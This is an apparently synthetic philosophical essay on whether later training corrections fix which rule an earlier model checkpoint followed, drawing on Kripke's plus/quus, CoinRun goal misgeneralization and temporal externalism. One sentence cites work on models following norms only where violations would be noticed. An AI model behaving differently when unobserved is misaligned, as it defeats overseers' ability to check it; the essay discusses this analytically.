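# Do later corrections settle which rule a trained AI model was following earlier?

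## What does it mean to say that an earlier version of a model was following a rule?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Developers choose a training procedure that adjusts these numbers, and the model's habits result from those adjustments. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

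After a model works, people still find answers they dislike, give feedback on them and train the model again. Each round rules out some readings of what they wanted. Suppose that only one reading remains after many rounds. One could say that the model was following that rule all along and had not yet been given the hard cases, or, about as naturally, that it was following some other rule, which the later training replaced. Whether the later corrections can settle this depends a good deal on what "following a rule" and "settle" mean.

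### How training gives a model its habits

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual tokens more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

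Those later stages begin with imitation, where developers show the model questions paired with good answers and it learns to predict the answers. People then say which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score text roughly as those people would. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure shifts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check can replace the reward model where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics.

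Real training recipes have more steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more selective text and 50 billion tokens with an emphasis on long documents. Training by imitation, on preference pairs and by reinforcement learning came after these stages.

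Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can load it later and run the model as it was at that moment. Ettinger and colleagues released all of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints. Developers can also train a single checkpoint further in several ways. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what the later stages of training change, follows three lines of training from the same Olmo 3 base model. One leads towards step-by-step reasoning, one towards conversation, and the third applies reinforcement learning to the base model with no imitation stage.

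A correction, in the sense used here, is feedback that arrives after a checkpoint was saved, on a kind of case that earlier feedback had left open or had judged differently. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning it acts on the parameters like this:

θ_new = θ_old + η · r · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the request, y for the model's answer and r for the reward. The term p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that request. The gradient ∇ gives the direction and relative size of the change to each parameter that would raise that probability fastest, and η keeps the step small. A positive reward makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Systems used in practice are much more complicated, but they keep this basic update.

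The model uses the same parameters for every request, so a correction about one kind of case can change its answers to others. The update produces a new set of parameters and leaves any checkpoint already saved to disk unchanged.

### A refund model

Suppose a shop trains a model to approve or refuse refund requests. Each request comes with or without a receipt and is for either under or over $100. In the first 1,000 items of feedback, the trainers reward the model for approving 600 requests under $100 with a receipt and for refusing 400 requests over $100 without one. The developers then save the model as checkpoint A.

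| Kind of request | Feedback before A | Receipt rule | Amount rule | Either rule | Both rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt, under $100 | 600 items, approval rewarded | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Receipt, over $100 | none | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |
| No receipt, under $100 | none | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |
| No receipt, over $100 | 400 items, refusal rewarded | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

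The receipt rule approves any request with a receipt, and the amount rule approves any request under $100. The either rule requires at least one of these conditions, and the both rule requires both. No other rule based on these two features fits the feedback. A rule has to give one verdict for each of the four kinds of request, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The feedback fixes two of the verdicts, which leaves 2² = 4 combinations for the other two.

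The middle rows of the table contain the distinguishing cases, inputs on which two candidate rules give different answers. A $250 request with a receipt separates the receipt rule from the amount rule, but not from the either rule, since the receipt and either rules both approve it. A case like a $40 request without a receipt separates the receipt rule from the either rule.

### The rule people want, the rule the model tracks, the rule people judge by

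If the shop's managers have wanted receipts to decide the matter from the start, that is the intended rule. This is a fact about the managers, and it would be true even if the training had failed completely.

The tracked rule is the rule, if there is one, that explains what the model does at a given checkpoint, including in cases it has not encountered. It therefore concerns the model's dispositions, meaning what it would do under given conditions. Checkpoint A has some disposition towards $250 requests with a receipt even if no customer ever sends one. Some philosophers say that following a rule requires intending to conform to it. Tracking a rule does not require this, so the term leaves open whether language models have intentions at all.

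A standard of assessment is a rule that somebody uses to judge outputs right or wrong. An outside auditor might judge the shop's refunds by consumer law, which need not match what the managers wanted or what the model does. PhilPapers' *Rule Following*, an overview of the philosophical literature, describes a rule as something that can help to generate and explain an action, and that an action can accord or conflict with. A tracked rule has to help explain the model's outputs, while a standard of assessment only has to sort them into right and wrong, and people can apply it to a model even if it played no part in shaping that model.

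The gap between intended and tracked rules is a practical problem. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that examples of good behaviour often underspecify the lesson developers want a model to draw from them. In one experiment (recounted in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*), they trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another on documents that explained them by affordability. They then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux, and the models generalized to different values. A complete record of the fine-tuning examples would therefore not have been enough to determine which values a given model had picked up, because these also depended on its earlier training.

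A tracked rule also belongs to one checkpoint at a time. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers keep updating a model after they evaluate it, the evaluation describes an earlier snapshot rather than the model that is running.

### There may be no single rule

The definition of a tracked rule includes the words "if there is one" because a model may not be tracking any rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small models to turn statements into questions. Every question in training fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. The rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

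Qin and colleagues repeated the training with 50 random seeds, the numbers that govern the chance elements of a run, on several mixes of data. All the runs were perfect on familiar kinds of sentence. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, the runs that stabilized ended up following the grammatical rule either 100% or 0% of the time, so each had settled on a single rule. The rest kept swinging between the two rules, and their results varied across tests made every 2,000 training steps. For a checkpoint from one of those runs, the best answer may be that it was partly following each rule. These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and a commercial model might be more stable or less.

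A larger model showed something similar. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 simple arithmetic examples such as f(13, 17) = 15. Adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second gives the right answer to every example. On cases that distinguish the rules, such as f(17, 5), where they give 19 and 3, 65.3% of the answers fitted the first-number rule and 34.7% the second-number rule. This looks like one model that mixes the two rules, but the figures may be averages over several runs, each of which favoured one rule more strongly than the averages suggest. The mixture also depends on when the model is tested. In a diagnostic run, only 1.5% of answers fitted the first-number rule after a single pass through the 200 examples.

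Sometimes a model favours a rule only slightly. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on English text after removing the sentences that show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. On test sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb ("Dogs on the donkey play the cello"), the models preferred the grammatical version 56.04% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the first phase of training included those sentences and only the second phase left them out, the score rose to 61.49%. Both scores are probably too low to describe the models as following a rule.

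Checkpoint A could be like this. It might approve $250 requests with a receipt for shoes but refuse them for a television, or change its decision depending on how the request is worded. It would then have a set of partial habits that happen to agree with all four rules on the 1,000 requests in its feedback.

Suppose someone has the feedback log but not the checkpoint. The log fits four rules, so this person cannot tell which one A tracked. If A is disposed to refuse every $250 request with a receipt and approve every $40 request without one, whatever the wording, then it tracked the amount rule and the person only lacks the evidence to show it. This is a case of underdetermination. It is a case of indeterminacy if A's verdicts on the middle rows change with the spelling or with whether the request is for shoes or a television. There is then no fact about which of the four rules A tracked,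 so more evidence would not reveal one, though there would still be other facts about A, such as how likely it is to approve any particular request.

Some philosophers have worried that indeterminacy is normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the best-known version of this worry, Saul Kripke's sceptical challenge to the idea that there are facts about what words mean. The refund example depends only on a more modest indeterminacy, in which some models track a rule and others do not.

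### Two futures for the same checkpoint

Checkpoint A could have two different later histories, each with 50 corrections on the same requests. Of these requests, 25 have a receipt and are over $100, and 25 have no receipt and are under $100. In the receipt history, the trainers reward approving the first group and refusing the second. In the amount history, they reward the opposite verdict on every request. These histories are a branching pair, meaning that they start from the same checkpoint and correct it in opposite directions.

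At the end of the receipt history, only the receipt rule fits all 1,050 items of feedback, while at the end of the amount history, only the amount rule does. Checkpoint A is exactly the same file in both histories, so which rule was it following?

Someone who answers that the corrections fix A's rule could mean any of four things:

1. The corrections change the model that comes after A.
2. The corrections are evidence about which rule A tracked.
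3. The corrections help to make it the case that A tracked that rule.
4. The corrections set the standard by which people judge what A did.

Corrections change the later model, as they are meant to, but we can't infer anything about A from that change alone.

The record of corrections can be evidence about A because it may include A's own answers. In reinforcement learning the model answers before it gets its reward. If the trainers collect A's answers to all 50 requests before the first update, and A has approved 24 of the 25 expensive ones with a receipt, that is good evidence of how A was disposed to treat such requests. The verdicts the trainers reward are evidence of what the trainers want, and in this example they would have been the same whatever A had answered. On this reading of "fix", too, A already had or lacked the rule when the corrections arrived, and people were finding out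 about it.

The claim that later corrections help determine which rule A was following, rather than just provide evidence of it, is much stronger. Some descriptions do depend on later events. A goal in the tenth minute is the winning goal only because of what happens in the next eighty. Temporal externalism holds that what a word or thought means at one time can likewise depend partly on how it is used later. Applied to A, this would mean that A tracked the receipt rule in one history and the amount rule in the other, even though its parameters and dispositions were identical in both. That sounds absurd if tracking a rule is like weighing four kilos, which doesn't depend on later events, but harmless if it is like scoring the winning goal, which does.

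Setting a standard for a model's decisions takes less than showing that the model was following a rule. Managers who settle on the receipt rule can go back through A's decisions and mark its refusal of a $250 request with a receipt as wrong. If they settle on the amount rule instead, the same refusal counts as right. They can do this without learning anything about A or changing it. Because any output can fail a standard chosen afterwards, marking the refusal wrong by the receipt rule doesn't show that A was following that rule and slipped. A could only have slipped if it was tracking the receipt rule when it refused.

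## Why does past feedback leave several rules open?

Checkpoint A's log fits four refund rules because it covers only two of the four kinds of request. Feedback on the other two kinds would leave a single rule. But when a rule applies to an unlimited number of cases, feedback can't cover them all, so several rules remain open. The best-known argument for this uses the example of a person doing sums.

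### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers below 57. Somebody asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who objects that, going by what Jones has always meant by "plus", he should have said 5. According to the sceptic, Jones has been using the word for another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

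x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and they agree on every other sum Jones has done, so his past sums fit both functions. They differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke concedes that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but he holds that if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists ten candidate facts that Kripke examines and rejects.

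Kripke's sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory, faultless arithmetic and access to every fact about his own past behaviour and state of mind, so the problem is not that Jones lacks evidence or has forgotten what he meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if Jones still cannot point to a fact that makes plus the function he meant, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. In the terms used for checkpoint A, the sceptic moves from underdetermination to indeterminacy.

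Jones might reply that he learned a procedure. To add 68 and 57, he counts out 68 marbles, counts out 57 more, and then counts them all together. But he has used the word "count" only finitely often, so the sceptic can suggest that he meant "quount", which agrees with counting on every heap he has met so far. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule Jones cites in the same way. Kripke also rejects the reply that plus is the simpler hypothesis. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one guess about a fact to another, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule Jones meant. The most discussed reply appeals to what Jones was disposed to answer, but it is hard to apply to numbers too large for anyone to add.

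Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected in 1984 that the claim that nobody means anything is no longer scepticism. They argued that a sceptic doubts whether we can be certain what we mean, while this claim refutes itself. Kripke agrees that the conclusion is intolerable and goes on to address it.

Only part of Kripke's challenge applies to a checkpoint. To answer his sceptic, a fact must single out plus and also show why Jones *ought* to say 125. Checkpoint A can track a rule without being justified in its refund decisions, as long as one rule explains what it does. So tracking a rule is probably easier than meaning something in Kripke's sense, and someone could accept his argument about meaning and still hold that A tracks the amount rule. But his starting point still applies to checkpoints, because a finite record, however long, fits more than one rule.

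### What a community of correctors can offer

Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein a "sceptical solution", which accepts that no fact about Jones makes it true that he means addition by "plus", and asks instead when other people may say that he does. They may say so if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases and his mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful to them because, for example, a shopper who asks for five red apples needs a grocer who applies "five" and "red" as she does. Someone who has lived alone from birth has nobody to disagree with him, so whatever seems right to him is right, and the idea of a mistake does not apply.

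This solution looks promising for a model in training because many people can disagree with the model. The trainers' practice of correction would decide whether approving a $250 request with a receipt counts as right. That gives a standard for judging A's answer, but it does not explain why A gave it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) makes much the same point about language models. It argues that the practice determines which way of continuing is correct, but not what capacity produces it. It adds that speakers are held to a rule by an ongoing practice, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, a frozen set of judgements about fixed cases. This contrast is sharp for a saved checkpoint, which no correction alters, but weaker for a model that people keep correcting.

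Simon Blackburn raised a different difficulty, which is that a community's dispositions are finite too. Everyone's answers together fit addition, but they also fit a function that differs from addition only for numbers nobody will ever reach. Wright (1984) likewise held that the community is no better off than the lone speaker when it comes to objective meaning. A defender of the sceptical solution can reply that it was never meant to find a fact that fixes meaning, but then it offers little to someone who wants to know which rule A was following.

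If A approves expensive requests with a receipt and refuses cheap ones without, in both of the histories that branch from it, trainers who have settled on the receipt rule will find that its answers match their own, and so they may say that it follows their rule. Trainers who have settled on the amount rule will find the same answers odd. The two histories differ only in which trainers compare A's answers with their own.

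### Counting the rules that fit

A version of this problem arises in machine learning without a sceptic's argument. If each of n possible inputs gets a yes or a no, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the answers, and each is a function. Feedback on k of the inputs fixes k answers and leaves the other n − k free, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ functions fit the feedback. The refund log has feedback on two of four possible inputs, so 2⁴⁻² = 4 functions fit it.

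Suppose the shop adds a third feature, whether the customer bought the item within the last 30 days. There are now eight kinds of request. If the feedback covers three of them, 2⁵ = 32 functions fit it. Feedback on a fourth kind halves that to 16. For each of the four kinds still unlabeled, 8 of those functions approve the request and 8 refuse it. Counting the functions that fit favors neither answer for an unlabeled kind, however many other kinds have been labeled. With twenty yes/no features there are 1,048,576 kinds of request, and feedback on a thousand of them leaves 2 to the power of 1,047,576 functions. Customers actually write their requests in free text, which can vary practically without limit.

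Most of the functions in this count are arbitrary lists of verdicts that nobody would call a rule, and training does not pick among them at random. Learning systems have inductive biases, meaning they tend to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, for example, every run that stabilized ended up following one of the two grammatical rules. So although labels alone don't settle the function, the count doesn't show that a trained model has probably learned a strange one.

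### Scores that fit the same preferences

Much human feedback consists of comparisons between two answers. Developers often model such a comparison like this:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores.

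Take two refund requests. For a $40 request with a receipt, approving scores 2 and refusing scores 0, so the model of preferences gives approval a probability of sigmoid(2), about 0.88, of winning the comparison. For a $900 request without a receipt, refusing scores 1 and approving scores 0, which gives refusal sigmoid(1), about 0.73. Now add 10 to both scores for the $900 request, making them 11 and 10. The difference is still 1 and the probability still 0.73. The same happens with any constant c(x) that depends only on the request x:

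(r(a) + c(x)) − (r(b) + c(x)) = r(a) − r(b)

No number of comparisons between answers to the same request can distinguish these two sets of scores, even though they rank outcomes across requests differently. In the original set, approving the $40 request is the best outcome, with a score of 2. In the altered set, that approval still scores 2, but refusing the $900 request scores 11.

For a model that only answers the requests it gets, the disagreement is harmless. In the simple reinforcement update, the constant adds c(x) · ∇ log p(y | x) to each step, and this term averages to zero over the model's own answers:

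Σ p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇ p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The constant would matter to an agent that could influence which requests arrive, because the altered scores would reward it for attracting expensive requests without receipts. It would also mislead people who read the scores as a record of what the shop values, because the comparisons contain no information about which customers the shop prefers.

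Missing comparisons cause more trouble than shifted scores. If nobody has ever compared approving and refusing a $250 request with a receipt, either option could have the higher score, so the feedback doesn't settle whether to approve the request. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction. Some changes to a reward function, such as rescaling it, leave the ranking of all possible behaviours unchanged. In other cases, the best behaviour under two reward functions differs in some situations, but the system has only met situations where it is the same. The paper's experiments show what a trained agent can do outside those situations.

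### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

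Both "go right" and "go to the wall" explain this. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which favours "go right". Training had also produced a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The part that chose the moves and the part that valued positions had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, so the question of which rule the system had learned has to specify a part.

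How often such an agent gets the coin is, by itself, weak evidence of whether it is seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

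Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of new agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere in the level. A few distinguishing cases can evidently improve generalization a lot, even if they don't cover every position a coin might take.

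A rule can survive in a model even when feedback contradicts it. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to head for that corner. When researchers instead scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner. The count of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ functions assumes that the model fits every label, which a real model may not do.

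In another maze, the agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its rewards had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from something else, presumably the network and the way it learns.

All these agents were small networks in simple games, so their behaviour doesn't show how often large language models misgeneralize. The agents that saw scattered coins in 2% of levels were new agents trained on that mixture, not corrected copies of the agent that ran past the coin, so their success is no reason to redescribe that earlier agent as a coin-seeker.

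### Long sums

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on addition, Kripke's own example, using numbers up to a certain length, and tested them on longer ones. The rule is the same for longer numbers, so a model that had learned it should keep answering correctly, or at least get worse gradually. The table gives the share of entirely correct answers for four of the six, including one model in two versions. The other two, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, were right on only 30% and 36% of sums even at the lengths used in training.

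| Model | Longest numbers in training | Familiar lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with added digit positions | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

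The plus/quus problem doesn't seem to predict the collapse on longer numbers, although the paper presents it as doing so. Kripke's argument applies just as well to someone who never gets a sum wrong, so it predicts neither success nor failure. The results do raise a question Kripke also faced, which is whether a wrong answer shows a different rule or a failure to carry out the right one, since a person who gets a 35-digit sum wrong on paper has usually been adding.

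Some of the evidence points to trouble with execution. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether the model can represent them and whether it can add them. The added digit positions in the table help a model line up the columns but contain no procedure for carrying, yet they raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to about a third. Some of the ordinary model's difficulty was therefore probably in lining up the columns, although the improved version is a separately trained model and cannot show what the ordinary one was doing.

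A test on school word problems is more direct. Ten models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, each wrote a formula for one problem and applied it to a second problem with the same structure but different quantities. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the quantities had up to 13 digits. The errors were in the arithmetic, not the formula. One can still ask which rule it followed in the arithmetic, much as the sceptic asks Jones what he meant by "count".

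Correct answers are also poor evidence of which rule a model followed. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit procedure for adding column by column and had them write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the steps were correct in only 24 of them. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps led to 100000 but it gave the right answer, 96460, so those steps did not produce its answer.

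The pattern of errors could help separate the two explanations. A model following a quus-like rule would give a particular wrong answer beyond a boundary, such as 5 every time, while a model making slips in addition would give answers that are nearly right, with more errors where there is more to carry. Barman and colleagues scored each answer as entirely right or wrong, which hides this difference. Their results show that the models could not reliably add longer numbers, but leave open whether addition was the rule they were failing to carry out. If a model scores near zero as soon as the numbers get one or two digits longer, "addition up to 15 digits" may well be the better explanation, or there may be no single rule.

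Barman and colleagues also answer some of the standard solutions proposed for Kripke's problem. One solution appeals to dispositions, and they reply that we can also ask whether a disposition is a plus or a quus disposition. Another appeals to inductive bias. They reply that engineers could in principle program a transformer, the type of network behind these models, to follow any computable procedure, but this does not show that it will learn such a procedure from examples.

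That is a fair reply to a sceptic who wants a justification, but it is too quick as an answer to what a checkpoint tracks. Barman and colleagues themselves say that their best result depends mostly on the bias supplied by the digit positions. The feedback log leaves many functions open, but the log together with the architecture, the starting parameters, the order of the data and the other details of the run produced one particular checkpoint. Any question still open after that is about the checkpoint itself, and a longer log won't settle it.

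### What a correction narrows

Suppose that A tracks the amount rule, and that the trainers then correct the model towards the receipt rule. The first reward for approving a $250 request with a receipt rules out the amount rule as what the trainers want, even though A tracked that rule. By the end, anyone who reads the log can tell which rule the trainers want, at least if the trainers' feedback has been consistent. But the model has changed in the meantime, and if the training has worked, the latest version follows the receipt rule.

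A correction narrows down which rule the trainers want, but it also changes the model, whereas a clue in a guessing game leaves the secret object unchanged. Only A's own answers, rewarded or not, can narrow down what A was tracking.

Later corrections narrow down what the trainers want less reliably than they seem to, because some contradict earlier feedback. If the trainers start refusing a kind of request that they used to approve, no function fits the whole log. Somebody then has to decide which labels to set aside, and whether the trainers had made a mistake or have changed their minds. That decision determines which rule counts as the intended one at the time A was saved, and it can't be made from the labels alone.

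### Arriving at a rule without knowing it

In 1967 E. Mark Gold precisely defined learning from an endless series of examples. The learner states a hypothesis after each example, and it identifies the target in the limit if it eventually settles on a correct hypothesis and never changes it. It may be wrong any finite number of times before then, and the definition doesn't require that anyone can tell when the last change has happened.

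For example, let quus-m be the function that matches addition when both numbers are below m and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's function is then quus-57. The learner knows that the target is either plus or one of these functions, and the examples eventually include every pair of numbers. It guesses plus until an example contradicts that guess. After that, it guesses quus-m with the smallest m that fits the examples so far.

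If the target is quus-57, the examples will eventually include 56 + 3 with the answer 59 and 57 + 1 with the answer 5. Only quus-57 fits both, so the learner can then be sure it has the right rule. If the target is plus, the learner's first guess is right and it never changes that guess, but neither it nor anyone else can ever be sure. When the largest number so far is 1,000, quus-1001 also fits every example, and after a million more examples, quus-m will still fit for some larger m.

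Barman and colleagues object that this kind of learning assumes words keep a constant meaning as the examples accumulate, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. In training, it also requires the more ordinary assumption that the target stays the same. If the target is the trainers' intended rule and they do not change their minds, we can treat each successive version of the model as a guess at that rule. If the guesses settle on the receipt rule, we learn where the sequence ended up but not whether A followed that rule, because A was an earlier guess and Gold's definition allows any finite number of those to be wrong. If the target is instead the rule that A tracked, the learner is a person who studies A, and the examples have to be A's own answers, since each correction may have changed the answers that later versions give.

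Even with a fixed target and unlimited time, feedback can identify the right rule only if the examples eventually contradict every wrong one. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that feedback on behaviour cannot distinguish a norm that a model holds unconditionally from one it follows only where someone would notice a violation, because no training record shows what the model does where violations go unnoticed.

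## Can later use settle what a word meant earlier?

People's past use of a word usually fits more than one meaning, much as Jones's sums fitted both plus and quus. Temporal externalists, whose debate developed separately from Kripke's, think that later facts help determine which meaning the word had. On their view, events in 1750 may help settle what a speaker meant by a word in 1650, even a word as ordinary as "gold".

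### Which use counts

Most philosophers accept that the meaning of a word depends on how people use it, but they disagree about which use matters. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, distinguishes three theses:

- The current-use thesis: the current use of a word determines its current meaning.
- The past-use thesis: the past and current use of a word determines its current meaning.
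- The future-use thesis: the past, current and future use of a word determines its current meaning.

"Use" here includes what the whole community says, what its members are disposed to say, and the surroundings they say it in. "Determines" means that two communities alike in all the relevant use must also be alike in meaning.

The current-use thesis lost support in the 1970s, when Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued for externalism, the view that what a speaker means depends partly on things outside her head. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. In the sixteenth century nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, yet most philosophers who consider the case judge that people on Earth were talking about water and their doubles were not. History seems to matter as well. A student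 can refer to Thales by name, even if most of what she believes about him is false, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that began with him. But a word's meaning can still change over time, as when "meat", which used to mean solid food in general, came to mean animal flesh.

Temporal externalists usually defend the future-use thesis, the thesis that a word's meaning depends on future use as well as past and present use. Later speakers can still make mistakes or change the subject. In *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, Jackman complains that critics often take the thesis to mean that future use settles meaning by itself.

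### Gold, platinum and zebras

Before modern chemistry, the standard tests for gold included whether a metal was malleable and whether it dissolved in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. In Jackman's account, platinum passed these tests too. In the eighteenth century, chemists found tests that distinguished the two metals. Platinum was then a tiny part of what people called gold, so they concluded that they had been mistaking another metal for gold. When large deposits of platinum turned up in South Africa in the 1920s, people already called the metal platinum.

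Suppose instead that the South African platinum had come into circulation in 1710, before anyone had the new tests. So much of it might have entered the "gold" supply that people would have come to regard gold and platinum as two kinds of gold, just as nephrite and jadeite are two kinds of jade. They would then have taken seventeenth-century speakers to have been talking about both metals.

The real history is probably less tidy, if only because platinum is silvery rather than yellow, and Jackman doesn't want to rely too heavily on the details. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) gives another case, adapted from the philosopher Mark Wilson. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra found in Kenya. A few years later they introduced "Chapman's zebra" for one found in what is now Zimbabwe. They later discovered that the two interbreed near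 the Zambezi river and blend gradually into each other, so both are races of one species. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have followed Grant's zebra south and applied its name to the whole species.

The difference affects whether people in 1820 were right. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones don't, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, was true if the name covered only the Kenyan animals and false if it covered the species.

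### The argument from continuity

The argument for the future-use thesis can be set out using the gold case:

1. Seventeenth-century speakers meant gold by "gold", and did not mean gold or platinum.
2. If platinum had come into circulation in 1710, seventeenth-century speakers would have meant gold or platinum.
3. The two histories are exactly alike until 1710, so seventeenth-century speakers have the same past and current use in both.
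4. Therefore past and current use do not determine what those speakers meant.
5. Use determines meaning.
6. Therefore later use helped to determine what those speakers meant.

The example stipulates that the two histories are alike until 1710. The claims about what seventeenth-century speakers meant, or would have meant, rest on what Jackman calls Continuity. We describe what earlier people said and thought in our own words, as if those words had kept their meaning. When a historian writes that an alchemist wanted to make gold, she uses "gold" in our sense, which excludes platinum. In the other history, a historian would describe the alchemist's wishes with a word that covers both metals, and this would seem just as natural to her.

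Jackman also argues that anyone who already counts past use toward a word's meaning has little reason to exclude future use. People who use a word take part in a practice that began before them and will go on after them. It would be arbitrary to say that the practice ends with a speaker's latest remark, because tomorrow the speaker would have to say the same of a newer remark and count today's as past use.

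The argument's weak point is the step from how people describe the past to how the past was. Reinikainen (2022) objects in *Meaning in time* that we may take earlier speakers to have meant what we mean even if they didn't. Historians may also translate the alchemist's word as "gold" simply because the translation is good enough, since almost nothing he said depended on whether the word applied to platinum.

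In a related objection, Jessica Brown (2000) argued that externalism is plausible only if it fits the way we ordinarily judge what people say, and that we don't treat evidence about future usage as relevant to whether a remark made today is true. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, replies that Brown has described people's theories about meaning, which often conflict with what they do. He says that if he could see three years ahead, and saw that scientists no longer classed a certain substance as a protein, he would conclude that it probably isn't a protein now. This answers the claim that we would ignore such evidence, but it gives the future-use thesis little support. Those scientists have presumably learned something about the substance, and someone who thinks the meaning of "protein" is already fixed would also want to know what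 they learned.

### A silver bird or a silver house

The best-known test case comes from a 1982 paper by Wilson. A people he calls the Druids live on a remote island and speak something like an old form of English. Every bird on the island can fly, and nothing else there does. In one version of the story, the islanders first see an aeroplane in the air and call it a great silver bird. In the other, the aeroplane crashes in a remote spot, and when they find it on the ground months later, they call it a great silver house. When they later learn that such things fly, they conclude that some houses can fly.

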